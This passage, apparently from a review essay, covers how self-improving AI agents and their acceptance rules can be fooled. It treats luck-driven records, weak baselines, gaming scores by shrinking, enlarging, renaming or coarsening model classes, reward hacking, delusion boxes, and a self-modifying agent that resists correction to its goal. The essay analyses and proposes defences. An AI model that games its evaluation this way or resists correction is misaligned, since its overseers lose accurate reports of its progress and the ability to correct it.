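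*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* tested two rules that required a new model to be acceptable in comparison with every previously approved model. Both controlled gradual deterioration in the simulation. Such rules can become very demanding when quality is measured in several ways. If "acceptable" means nearly as good on each measure, a diagnostic model has to come close to both the highest sensitivity and the highest specificity of any approved model, even if no single model achieved both.

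Noise is a more serious problem, because a record may be due to luck. Suppose the system tests ten forecasters of the 85-or-15 kind, each on a different month of 30 independent days. Each forecaster's true loss is about 0.61 bits a day, but the best of the ten monthly scores will average about 0.38 bits, even though none of the forecasters is better than the others.

Suppose the agent finds a real improvement, a forecaster that always gives 89% or 11%, is right about those odds and has a true loss of 0.50 bits. In a one-month test, it has only about a 30% chance of beating the record, but it would have about a 67% chance of beating one of the older forecasters in a fresh one-month test. The best-ever rule would therefore usually reject the better model in favour of a lucky one, and later candidates would still have to beat the lucky score.

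Longer tests reduce the problem. With a year of test days for each forecaster, the typical record would be about 0.54 bits and the better model would have about a 75% chance of beating it. Another option is to keep the model that set the record, discard its old score, and retest it alongside each candidate, which roughly doubles the testing.

Chen and colleagues calculated how much apparent progress luck can produce under this kind of rule. Their hypothetical loop tests a starting agent and then N proposals, none of which is any better or worse. It accepts a proposal whenever the score beats the best so far. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, each of the first i scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the i-th score sets a record with probability 1/i. The expected number of accepted proposals is therefore

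1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

For 99 proposals, this is 4.2. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the reported gain will average about 2.5 times their standard deviation, even though the true gain is zero.

This calculation is relevant to AIDE², which has a best-ever baseline and a noisy grade. Srikanth and colleagues report that its main run accepted seven of 99 proposals, and that two further runs under the same protocol accepted two and four. The average of 4.3 is almost exactly what luck alone would produce. The comparison is rough, because AIDE² tests every agent on the same tasks, which makes the errors less independent, and because some proposals were too faulty to grade. Even so, the number of accepted changes is poor evidence that the agent improved.

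The size of the improvement is somewhat more informative. In the hypothetical loop, luck would explain the main run's gain of 0.075 only if the standard deviation of the grade were about 0.03. The strongest evidence comes from the four outside benchmarks, where both the final agent and an earlier one from step 47 did better than the starting agent. But the final agent and the step 47 agent each did better than the other on two benchmarks, so the changes after step 47 may have brought little general improvement.

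Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that one lucky acceptance can derail the rest of the search, because later proposals build on it. The final AIDE² agent had a safeguard against lucky scores when choosing between solutions to a task. It penalized each solution according to how far its score was from the median of the leading group. When the researchers replayed the outside tests, they found that the penalty had never changed the ranking, so it had never affected the agent's choice.

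Other systems show the same effect. Chen and colleagues describe one, Athanor, whose developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Researchers can estimate the effect directly by running the whole loop with shuffled feedback or with changes that cannot help, then measuring the apparent progress. Only 17 of the 90 studies in the review included a control of this kind.

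### Baselines in studies of self-improving agents

*AI4AI-Bench* avoids a weak baseline by running the original algorithm under the same conditions as the agent's version, including the time limit. The agent has no access to the final evaluation while it works. The average improvement over the original algorithm, which scores 0.1, was modest. The average score across 29 configurations of six AI systems was 0.166, and the best system averaged 0.250.

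Two methods can have the same time limit without both using it. One of the tasks is to remove about 70% of a language model's weights while doing as little damage as possible. The original method removes them in a single pass and does no training. Some agents added further training within the 12 hours allowed and reduced the model's perplexity from 53.4 to about 13, which is equivalent to reducing its log loss from about 5.7 bits per token to 3.7. The resulting model is better, and the rules permitted the extra training. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a clever method and how much would have come from any training. To separate the two, the original method would also need a standard round of training.

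A claim that an agent has become better at improving agents needs a different baseline. When a system improves itself, a larger gain late in the run could mean that the agent proposing changes has become more skilled, or that the agent receiving them has become easier to improve. Comparing versions with the same score doesn't separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues give the example of two systems with equal scores, one of which gains 0.1 from any proposing agent and the other 0.8. If an early agent worked on the first and a later agent worked on the second, their gains would differ by 0.7 even if the two agents were equally skilled.

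A same-start comparison avoids the problem by giving both proposing agents identical copies of one system and the same budget. The inconclusive AIDE² comparison, with final grades of 0.780 and 0.782, used this design. It compared a human-built agent with an improved agent, the best from the first 50 steps of the main run. Both started from the improved agent's code and worked for 50 steps. The improved agent reached its final range in about 20 steps and the human-built one in about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues did not claim that either was faster because there were so few runs.

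Some other studies report clearer gains. According to Chen and colleagues, MetaRSI's developers gave an original improver and an updated one identical copies of a system and equal budgets. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. Results can also depend on the underlying model. In a similar test of an older system, STOP, self-improvement produced a better improver with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

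Same-start comparisons are rare. Of the 90 studies in the review, 26 claim to have produced a better improver, and 23 of those report a related comparison. The new method does better in 22 of the 23, but only four use the same start and a matched budget. Seven others compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed. These comparisons show whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but not whether the later improver is better than the earlier one.

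Weak baselines are also a problem for claims about ordinary performance. Although 87% of the studies compare their system with some baseline, only 37% give the baseline a matching budget. 22% test the results of two or more complete runs, so it is usually hard to tell a reliable improvement from a lucky run.

These percentages are approximate, and some of them probably make the field look better than it is. An AI assistant classified most of the studies. A human independently classified a random sample, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174. In the full review, 60% of studies tested their systems on tasks not used in selection, compared with 45% in the checked sample. The review also covers only what researchers reported. A missing control leaves a claim untested, but does not show that the system failed to improve.

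## How can a change of model class make a failure look like progress?

Model-class laundering works even if the agent doesn't change the baseline. It takes four forms: removing good models from the class (contraction), adding models until one fits the test by memorization (expansion), giving a bad model a short name (re-description), and switching to an easier question (coarsening).

### Contraction

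Some acceptance rules score a model by its regret, which is its loss minus the loss of the best model in the class. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, defines regret over a whole record, as the extra bits a forecaster loses compared with whichever model in the class turns out to fit that record best. As a daily average, for a model m in a class M,

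regret(m) = L(m) − min L(m′), with the minimum taken over every m′ in M,

where L is the average log loss. Regret makes allowance for difficult data. If even the best model loses 0.90 bits a day in a changeable month, a model that loses 0.92 has done well, and its regret is only 0.02.

Suppose the class contains models A, B and C, which lose 0.60, 0.90 and 0.80 bits a day, and the agent is using model C. Its regret is 0.20 bits a day. If the agent deletes model A, model C becomes the best model in the class and the agent's regret falls to 0, although its forecasts haven't changed. Its regret would also be 0 if it deleted everything except the constant 50% forecast and used that.

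Removing models can only raise the minimum loss or leave it unchanged, so it never increases the regret of a model that remains. Finding a model that beats the current best does increase regret. If an agent that uses model A finds a model that loses only 0.45 bits, its regret rises from 0 to 0.15 before it changes any forecasts. An agent that can't adopt better models immediately therefore has a reason not to look for them.

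Scoring absolute loss stops contraction from improving the score, because model C loses 0.80 bits a day whatever else is in the class. The system then has to run the incumbent and the candidate on the same days, as it does with a frozen baseline. It could instead keep regret but calculate it against a frozen copy of the class. When candidates run on the same days, this ranks them exactly as absolute loss does, because it subtracts the same number from each one's loss.

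### Expansion

With absolute loss, the agent can still improve its score by enlarging the model class. Suppose the rule scores candidates on a 100-day record that the agent has already seen, and the enlarged class includes a separate table for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible records. One of these tables matches the actual record, so it gives every outcome in it a probability of 100% and loses nothing. The table has no information about later days, so from day 101 it gives each outcome a probability of 50% and loses 1 bit a day. It still replaces model A, which loses 0.60 bits a day on both old and new days.

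A ban on enlarging the class would also rule out real advances, such as letting the forecaster use air pressure. Memorization isn't always as obvious as it is in a table. Duersch and Catanach (2021), in *Parsimonious Inference*, fitted 20th-degree polynomials, which were more than flexible enough to pass through every point, to 12 data points. The standard precaution is to hold some points back and stop training when predictions for those points get worse. Even with 1,000 extra points held back, the fitted curves bent to follow the original 12.

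One response is to let the class grow but charge each model for its complexity.

### Minimum description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle treats learning as compression. Any regularity in a record lets it be written more briefly. In Grünwald's example, a one-line program can print 10,000 binary digits that repeat 0001. The shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the sequence itself.

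In the two-part version of MDL, the best model H for data D is the one that minimizes

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. The second term equals −log₂ P(D | H), which is the model's total log loss on the data. A forecaster that averages 0.60 bits a day therefore needs 60 bits for a 100-day record. *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the website of a prize for compressing text from Wikipedia, explains the sum in terms of files. The data go into a compressed archive, but the archive is useless without a decompressor that contains the model, so both count.

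Suppose a description of model A takes 20 bits, enough to pick it out of about a million alternatives. The constant 50% forecast takes 2 bits. The table takes 100 bits for its outcomes and 5 more to indicate that it is a table.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 50% forecast | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| Model A | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Table of the record | 105 | 0 | 105 |

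MDL selects model A because memorizing the record shortens the description of the data by 60 bits but lengthens the description of the model by 85. Grünwald defends this preference for simple models as a sensible strategy when data are scarce, not as a belief that the world is simple. He also acknowledges that MDL can choose badly when no model in the class comes close to the process that produces the data.

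### Re-description

These totals depend on the language in which the agent describes its models. Suppose the agent adopts a new language in which "0" means the table of the last 100 days, and every other description is a "1" followed by the old description. The language is unambiguous, and it makes every other model's description only one bit longer. Model A's total is now 81 bits and the table's is 1. The agent's best score has improved from 80 bits to 1, so the agent replaces Model A, a decent forecaster, with a table of past weather.

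New data would eventually reverse this. After n more days, the table's total is 1 + n bits and model A's is 81 + 0.6n, so model A has the lower total after 200 days. But if the agent can change its language again, it can make "0" the name of the full 300-day record, which brings the table's total back to 1 bit.

Grünwald describes the same danger with Markov chains, which predict each observation from a fixed number of earlier ones. If the language for describing chains may change with the length of the record, it can name only chains that replay a record of exactly that length, and MDL will then memorize the data however much there is. He therefore requires a language that does not change as data arrive. With any such language, two-part MDL eventually finds the true model in a wide range of cases, provided that a true model exists and the language can describe it.

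One compression program works much like the agent's new language. *Better Archiver with Recursive Functionality (BARF)* reports that the program reduces each of the 14 files in the Calgary corpus, a well-known benchmark, to one byte and can restore them correctly. A byte has only 256 possible values, so it can do little more than identify which file to restore. The contents have to come from somewhere else, and the program itself is about 1 MB.

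### The invariance theorem

A standard theorem seems to make the choice of language unimportant. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The length depends on the programming language, but Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proved in the 1960s that it doesn't depend on it very much. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant c such that, for every record x,

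|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for the second language, written in the first. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in the second language turns it into a program in the first that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so if c is the length in bits of the longer interpreter, switching languages either way adds at most c bits.

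But the theorem puts no limit on c. If the table's shortest description is 105 bits in the old language and 1 bit in the new one, then c must be at least 104, because an interpreter for the new language has to specify what "0" means and so has to contain the table. Giving a one-bit name to a patternless record of a million days would make c about a million.

The constant matters most when records are short. Over 100,000 days, model A saves 40,000 bits compared with forecasting 50% every day, so a constant of 104 bits is negligible. Over 100 days, it saves 40 bits, less than the constant. Even ordinary programming languages can cause this problem. A one-kilobyte interpreter is 8,192 bits long, while a plain list of ten years of wet and dry days takes about 3,650 bits. For small samples, as Grünwald notes, the chosen model may therefore depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax.

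Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ran into this problem in a different setting when they asked whether an AI could infer what a person wants from what they do. Behaviour results from both a person's goals and the way they plan, including any mistakes, so many combinations of goals and planning explain the same behaviour. They argue that choosing the simplest combination doesn't help, because absurd ones are among the simplest, such as one in which the person has no goals and simply acts that way.

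Armstrong and Mindermann point out an exception to their result. A degenerate language could encode the correct combination as the string "0" and every other combination as an extremely long string. Simplicity would then select the right answer, but only because the language's designer already knew it. They restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, and describe the question of which languages are reasonable as a long-standing open problem. A self-modifying agent could design a language in the same way to favour a wrong answer.

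Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, argues that no language is privileged. For any finite set of hypotheses and any finite amount of data, one can find a language that ranks the hypotheses by simplicity in any chosen order. This is compatible with the invariance theorem, because enough data will outweigh the bias of a language fixed in advance, but a suitable language chosen after the data are fixed can outweigh them. An agent that can rewrite its language after seeing the test is free to choose such a language. Muhlstein describes some of his results as rather informal, but this one follows easily from the example of the one-bit name.

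### Fixing the language

The obvious repair is to fix the language before the data arrive, and to count the bits needed to define any new language in the old one. Grünwald's account of codes gives a reason for this. A sender and a receiver agree on a code before either knows what the message will be. If the sender later invents a one-bit name for the message, the receiver can't decode it without a definition. In the rain example, defining "0" takes 105 bits and using it takes 1 more. The total of 106 bits is more than Model A's 80, so the agent keeps Model A.

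Muhlstein would object that this favours the old language merely because it is old. Whichever language one starts with does look simplest, because every other language needs an interpreter, but the old language has the advantage that the agent didn't design it around the test data. Muhlstein also argues that a learner's idea of simplicity can be useful when it reflects much earlier learning.

Compression contests already use rules of this sort. *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) requires the decompressor's language to be general-purpose, publicly available and not specifically designed to improve the ranking. It also ranks programs by the size of the compressed text plus the size of the decompressor. If the Calgary corpus benchmark also counted the decompressor, BARF's score would rise from 14 bytes to about 1 MB. The essay *hutter prize*, on the Wikipedia contest,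 explains that memorizing the answers only moves them from the compressed file into the model, and they count toward the score either way. The language rule's weak point is that someone must decide whether a language was designed to improve a score. A person can judge that in a public contest, but an automatic acceptance rule needs the size penalty.

The system also has to keep measuring modifications in the original language. Suppose each modification may add up to 5 bits to the total, and the system measures the next one in the modified language. The agent can then build the table into its language 5 bits at a time. After 21 modifications the language contains all 105 bits of the table, and using the table adds almost no bits to the total.

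Grünwald describes a refined version of MDL that avoids naming individual models altogether. It adds the loss of the best-fitting model in a class to a measure of the complexity of the whole class:

complexity(M) = log₂ Σ P̂(x),

where the sum covers every possible record x of the given length, and P̂(x) is the probability that the best-fitting model in M for that record gives to it. A class that can fit many different records has a high complexity. This measure can separate classes with the same number of parameters. Grünwald describes a test of two formulas, each with two parameters, that relate a physical stimulus to how strongly people perceive it. The more flexible formula fitted better in 67% of small samples, even though the other formula had generated the data.

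Renaming models doesn't change this measure, and expanding the class no longer helps. In a class that contains every possible 100-day table, each record gets a probability of 1 from its own table, so the sum is 2¹⁰⁰ and the complexity is 100 bits. Memorizing the record is then no better than forecasting 50% every day. But an agent that can choose the class after seeing the record can still cheat. If the class contains only the table of the actual record, the sum is 1, so the complexity and the loss are both 0, and the agent gets the best possible score of 0 bits.

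Grünwald claims that refined MDL is free of arbitrariness only when it compares classes from a given, finite list. Duersch and Catanach also count the length of the description of the class itself and of any assumptions about which of its models are most plausible. The class with a single table would then have a description about as long as the table. That length still depends on the interpreter that reads the description, so the agent must not be able to replace the interpreter.

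With a fixed language, the rule can also reject real advances. Suppose the concepts needed to use air pressure take 300 bits to define and reduce the loss from 0.60 to 0.50 bits a day. Over a 100-day record they save only 10 bits, so the rule rejects them. They would need 3,000 days, or about eight years, to save the 300 bits. If they also saved as much in forecasts of wind, fog, frost and storms, 600 days would be enough. The rule should therefore count the length of a new concept's definition once and count its benefits wherever the agent uses it.

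Large models raise a similar difficulty. *hutter prize* argues that the Wikipedia contest is "marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws", the finding that bigger models trained on more data predict better. The contest uses one gigabyte of text, so a model that takes up several gigabytes can't win, however well it predicts other text.

No program can find the shortest description of every record in a general-purpose language, so practical versions of MDL use more limited languages. But a limited language may be unable to express a new idea. If the agent's language can describe only polynomials of yesterday's rainfall, no description, however long, can express a model that uses air pressure.

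### Coarsening

Favouring models with short descriptions does not help if the agent changes what is being predicted. Suppose it rains on half of all days in the town model A forecasts for, independently of the days before. A candidate stops forecasting tomorrow's weather and instead forecasts whether it will rain at all in the next seven days. The chance that all seven will be dry is 1 in 128, so the candidate always gives rain a probability of 99.2%. Its expected loss is 0.07 bits per forecast, compared with 0.60 for model A. The candidate uses only the town's overall frequency of rain, and its description is very short, so it would also do better under MDL.

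Merging outcomes never increases log loss, because the probability of "rain or snow" is at least as high as the probability of either alone. In the extreme case, merging every outcome into "some kind of weather" produces a forecast that is always correct and has zero log loss.

Absolute loss also penalizes the reverse change, in which the agent switches to a harder and more informative question. Suppose a candidate forecasts which of five ranges tomorrow's rainfall will fall into, with "none" as one of the five. Its loss is 1.30 bits a day, more than twice model A's, so the rule rejects it. But adding its probabilities for the four wet ranges gives a chance of rain, and when it is scored only on whether it rains, its loss is 0.55 bits a day. The candidate forecasts rain better than model A and also forecasts how much will fall.

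The rule avoids both errors if it requires every candidate, whatever its vocabulary, to translate its predictions into forecasts of the old kind of observation, and then scores those forecasts. The five-range candidate passes with 0.55 bits. The weekly candidate can do no better than forecast a 50% chance of rain every day, so it loses 1 bit a day and fails. *Epistemic Integrity Theorem (EIT)* (2026) includes a requirement of this type, under which an agent can't endorse a modification that has no such translation.

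A translation requirement doesn't block the other three forms. A table of past weather uses the old vocabulary and predicts the old days perfectly, so the rule must also test on new days or penalize the model's length. Deleting model A doesn't change the vocabulary either, so an agent can still use contraction to game a rule that scores regret. The translation can also contain memorized answers. An agent could attach a list of the test days' weather to its weekly forecaster, call the list a translation and score 0. To prevent this, the system should fix the translation before the test days occur and use the same translation in deployment.

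Some legitimate simplifications pass the test. If the agent's daily forecasts for a month ahead were never better than assigning a 50% chance of rain, it can replace them with a forecast of the month's total rainfall, because translating that forecast back into a 50% chance each day loses nothing. If the daily forecasts had a little skill, the test rejects the change even if everyone would find the monthly total more useful. Comparing losses can't settle whether to give up the daily forecasts in that case, because the answer depends on what the agent ought to predict.

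The harder case is an advance that reveals a fault in the old observations. Suppose the rain gauge stands near a lawn sprinkler that wets it on some dry mornings. Model A has learned the timing of these wet readings without representing the sprinkler, and loses 0.60 bits a day on the gauge's readings. A candidate based on air pressure loses only 0.45 bits on actual rainfall but 0.75 on the readings, so the rule rejects it. The candidate could pass if it also modeled the gauge as getting wet from either rain or the sprinkler. But the agent would first have to discover the sprinkler, and the rejection looks correct until someone inspects the gauge.

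## Does judging changes by the agent's present standards block these moves?

Several of the moves described so far change the standard along with the agent. A forecast of weekly rain scores well only if the new question replaces the old one, and a table of past weather looks simple only in a language invented for it. One defence is to have the current agent judge every candidate by its present standards. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and evaluates the future by its current utility function, which assigns a number to how good each course of events is.

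### Three ways to value the future

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent acts on the world at every step and also picks the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. A policy is a complete rule for choosing an action after any history. It can already include how to respond to new observations, so ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies later utilities by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

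What they call a realistic agent values an action as

Q = E[uₜ + γ V(πₜ₊₁)],

where uₜ is the utility of the next step according to the present utility function, and V(πₜ₊₁) is the value, by that same function, of letting the successor's policy πₜ₊₁ act from then on. An ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will stay in charge. A hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with whatever utility function it will have at the time.

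| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to act | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Changes its goal to something trivial |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Current | Future | Resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility function to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent does so at once, because every position will then count as perfect and its total value will be 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible. The equivalent acceptance rule for the rain forecaster would score each candidate by the candidate's own standards, so a candidate that defined every penalty as zero would win.

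An ignorant agent expects to act as before whether or not it rewrites its goal, so it has no reason to rewrite the goal or to avoid a rewrite that ruins it.

The proof that realistic agents are safe goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy is optimal by the original utility function, and the agent considers a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, the successor's expected value is strictly lower than the current policy's, and the agent does not choose it. Any successor it does choose must also be optimal, so the same argument applies to that successor's choice. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee covers every optimal policy, but only for histories that the agent's own actions can lead to. According to them, Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified,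 which is also true of ignorant agents.

Realistic agents can still make useful changes, such as a rewrite that computes the same decisions faster, because the utility function doesn't penalize modification itself. But the agent has to know which successor each of its actions would produce. Everitt and colleagues assume this knowledge and call relaxing the assumption an important next step. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold rarely has this knowledge, so systems like AIDE² run their candidates to see how they perform.

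Everitt and colleagues define performance by the original utility function, so they call the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological. If that function is wrong, the agent will resist having it corrected. The agent may also remove its habit of exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. A forecaster of this kind might stop trying unfamiliar models.

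Whether the result helps against baseline gaming depends on what the utility function refers to. An agent that minimizes its absolute log loss on fixed days gains nothing by deleting model A, the incumbent that loses 0.60 bits a day. But the proof requires a utility function that does not depend on the agent's modifications. Regret against the agent's remaining models does depend on them, and so does any reward for beating a baseline that the agent can reset. An agent with either goal could judge every change by its current standards and still delete its best models.

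Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out the delusion box either, where an agent tampers with its own evidence. They note that an agent that refuses to rewrite its utility function might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins.

### Changing beliefs instead of goals

The proof also holds fixed the agent's belief function, which gives the probability of each possible next observation after any history. Modifications can change the policy or the utility function but not the belief function, and the probabilities don't depend on which modifications the agent has made. Everitt and colleagues call this second condition mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. Both conditions are plausible for a chess player, but the modifications that matter most for a rain forecaster are changes to its predictive model, which the framework rules out.

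One could cover such changes by treating forecasts as actions, so that a new model is a new policy for issuing forecasts. The theorem would then apply, but the incumbent would judge the new forecasts by its old beliefs. Suppose that on a certain kind of evening the incumbent gives a 70% chance of rain and a candidate, using the same data, gives 90%. The incumbent expects an average loss of 0.88 bits from its own forecast and 1.10 from the candidate's, so it rejects the candidate. If it actually rains after 90% of such evenings, the average loss is 0.64 bits for the incumbent and 0.47 for the candidate.

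This would happen with any two different forecasts, because log loss is strictly proper. Strict propriety removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it also prevents the incumbent from recognizing a more accurate rival by comparing the future losses it expects from each.

An agent can sometimes foresee the benefit of a change. If its model already links air pressure to rain, it can expect a barometer to improve its forecasts, because it expects to learn from the readings. But it can't foresee the benefit of a relationship to which its model assigns zero probability.

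Hibbard has his agents choose a model by looking back. They adopt the program q that maximizes

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|),

where h is the recorded history, P(h | q) is the probability that q gives to it, and |q| is the length of q in bits. Taking logarithms turns this into two-part MDL. He also suggests a separate training objective for learning the model. The agent would pursue it until its predictions were accurate enough, then switch to its real goal, with further periods of training where necessary.

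A better model can win under this rule because the rule scores models on the observations, whatever the incumbent expected. The agent can therefore recognize improvement by its present standards if it applies its present scoring rule to new observations. If it also uses its present beliefs to predict how each candidate will score, it can only confirm those beliefs. But scoring on past observations again raises the questions of who chose the history and which language is used to measure the program's length.

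### Agents that make small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues' agents always take the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but let the agent fall slightly short. If its choices can be worse than the best by some small amount ε, the value it loses by step t can be as large as

min(ε / γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ)),

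up to a constant factor. This loss grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose.

The growth comes from discounting. A loss of x that arrives t − 1 steps from now is worth only γ^(t − 1) x today. An agent that overlooks losses worth up to ε today can therefore accept a modification that causes a loss of ε / γ^(t − 1) when it takes effect.

With γ = 0.95, the agent can never expect more than 20 units of value. If ε is 0.01, or one part in 2,000 of that maximum, the worst-case loss in the formula reaches 20 after about 150 steps. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, it reaches the new maximum of 100 after about 920 steps. Agents that care less about the future deteriorate faster. This loss grows exponentially, whereas drift caused by an acceptance rule's tolerance grows by at most a fixed amount with each modification.

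Mistaken knowledge has a milder effect. Tětek and colleagues examined agents that optimize perfectly but have a slightly inaccurate utility function, slightly inaccurate beliefs about their environment, or a slightly wrong discount rate. In each case, the ability to self-modify makes the worst case no worse, and the loss does not grow with time. With γ = 0.95 and an error of 0.01, the formulas give a loss of about 0.4 of the 20 units for a wrong utility function and about 6.4 for wrong beliefs. The agent keeps doing what is best according to its almost correct information, and it would judge any modification that departed from this to be worse.

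For a forecaster, the result about beliefs is only partly reassuring. An agent that judges modifications by its mistaken beliefs won't modify itself in ways that make those beliefs worse, but it won't knowingly modify itself to correct them either. If it also optimizes imperfectly, exponential loss is possible again.

Tětek and colleagues analyze the worst case. Their agent can make any modification at any time, nobody can correct it, and its errors can be as large as ε at every step. They acknowledge that large errors might more realistically be rare, and that their results don't imply that every such agent would do this badly. They suspect, but haven't proved, that a range of more realistic models would show similar growth. They do show that near-perfect optimization isn't enough to secure a slightly weakened form of Everitt and colleagues' guarantee.

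### Modification-Considering Value Learning

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built an algorithm that judges changes by the agent's current standards, and tested it on agents with neural networks. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* describes it as a wrapper around ordinary reinforcement learning. The underlying agent stores its experiences and trains on samples of them. Each experience records a situation, an action, the reward, and the situation that followed. The wrapper treats every new experience as a proposed modification, because learning from it would change the agent.

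The agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which estimates total future reward. When a new experience arrives, the algorithm makes two copies of the agent. It trains one copy on the stored experiences and the other on those plus the new one, with the same number of training updates for each (between 500 and 7,500 in the simpler tasks). It then simulates both copies, typically for 20 runs of 30 steps, and scores them with the current reward model and value function, which it freezes for the comparison. If the copy trained with the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the algorithm stores the experience. Otherwise, it discards the experience and resets the environment.

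In one test task, the agent must move a box upward by stepping on arrows. A cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5 each time the agent presses it, and an agent that maximizes reward keeps returning to the cell and pushes the box down. When the agent first presses the cell, the copy that learns from this experience starts pushing the box down too. The current estimator has learned to predict rewards for moving the box up, so this copy scores worse and the algorithm rejects the experience. In a variant where a similar bonus didn't interfere with the task, the algorithm accepted every experience.

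Opryshko and colleagues tested agents on four grid-based puzzles and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In one robot task, an arm earned a one-time bonus of 50 if it stayed in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. In all seven tasks, the ordinary agents exploited the flawed reward, while the agents with the wrapper performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

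They also considered a common alternative, which is to penalize an agent for straying from a policy known to be safe. For each grid puzzle, they checked whether any penalty strength would rank the ideal policy above both the safe policy and the one that exploits the reward. In one puzzle, no such strength existed in any run. In the others, the share of runs where one existed ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the puzzle and the method. Where the best behaviour differs greatly from the safe behaviour, a penalty strong enough to stop the agent from exploiting the reward also stops it from improving.

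Training both copies for many steps was essential. A simpler version that compared the agent before and after each single update did not reliably prevent exploitation, because by the time the agent's behaviour changed, its value function and reward model had already learned to rate the new behaviour highly. Judging changes by present standards therefore helps only if the agent applies those standards before the experience has altered them.

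Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the current estimator scores each copy within ε of its true value under the intended reward, the algorithm rejects every experience that would lower the true value by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The factor of two arises because the estimator could overrate one copy by ε and underrate the other by ε.

With an accurate simulation and enough runs, this error is at most

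ε = ((1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)) ε_R + γⁿ ε_Q,

where n is the number of simulated steps, and ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function for any situation and action. With the settings used in most of the grid puzzles, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, a reward-model error of 0.01 contributes about 0.16, and the value function contributes about a fifth of its own error. The bound is pessimistic, because the same estimator scores both copies and many of its errors cancel. But it depends on the largest error anywhere, including in situations that the agent has never met.

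The algorithm starts with a set of experiences free of exploitation, which gives the estimator its standards. For the puzzles, Opryshko and colleagues collected these experiences in safe versions of the environment, which lacked the flaw. For the robots, random movement was enough, because it was unlikely to trigger the flaw. Without this preparation, the algorithm did no better on the box task than an ordinary agent. With 100 training steps in the safe version, some runs avoided exploitation, and with 300, all of them did. The protection therefore comes partly from the people who chose those first experiences.

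In another control, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after this preparation, let the agent keep learning, and accepted every experience without a check. These agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check made the clearest difference in a puzzle where a supervisor is sometimes absent. Without the check, nine of ten runs in that puzzle ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. So most of these tasks show the value of learning a sound reward model early, and only one gives a clean comparison in favour of checking each experience.

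The method also depends on the current estimator's weaknesses. If the reward model already rewards the wrong thing, the algorithm accepts experiences that reinforce the mistake. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent repeatedly collected boosts and ignored the course. Adding more supervisors to the puzzle changed only its appearance, but it made detection less consistent because the networks predicted rewards poorly in the unfamiliar scene.

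The standard also changes over time, because the reward model trains on what the algorithm accepts. To save computation, the algorithm accepts experiences without a check if their reward is within a threshold of the predicted reward. Opryshko and colleagues say that exploitation must therefore raise the reward by more than this threshold for the check to catch it. If a flaw gave slightly more reward each time, it might stay below the threshold while the reward model learned to predict the higher amount. Their experiments don't test this. Even with the shortcut, training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

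One puzzle contains a version of the delusion box: the agent has to water tomatoes, but stepping onto a bucket makes every tomato appear watered. The algorithm prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when its simulations used a model that tracked the real tomatoes. Likewise, a rain forecaster would need to simulate the weather, not just the gauge's readings, to see what is wrong with covering the gauge.

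### The Epistemic Integrity Theorem

The Axionic project is a series of papers about which changes to itself an agent can coherently endorse. It applies the agent's present standards directly to predictive models. The work appears to be self-published. One of the papers, *The Axionic Commitments*, lists David McFadzean and the language model ChatGPT 5.2 as authors, and *Against Vibe Alignment* (2025) treats co-authorship with a language model as a methodological concern.

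The theorem concerns agents that evade a rule by corrupting the model they use to apply it. Suppose an agent may keep a reservoir full only if the chance of a flood is below 1%. It could evade the rule by replacing an accurate weather model with an optimistic one. *IV.4 — Responsibility Attribution Theorem (RAT)*, which summarizes a related result about avoidable harm, lists optimistic models, narrowed uncertainty and discarded predictors as ways to escape responsibility. It relies on the Epistemic Integrity Theorem to exclude them.

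*IV.3 — Epistemic Integrity Theorem (EIT)*, a set of reading notes on the theorem, gives its central condition as

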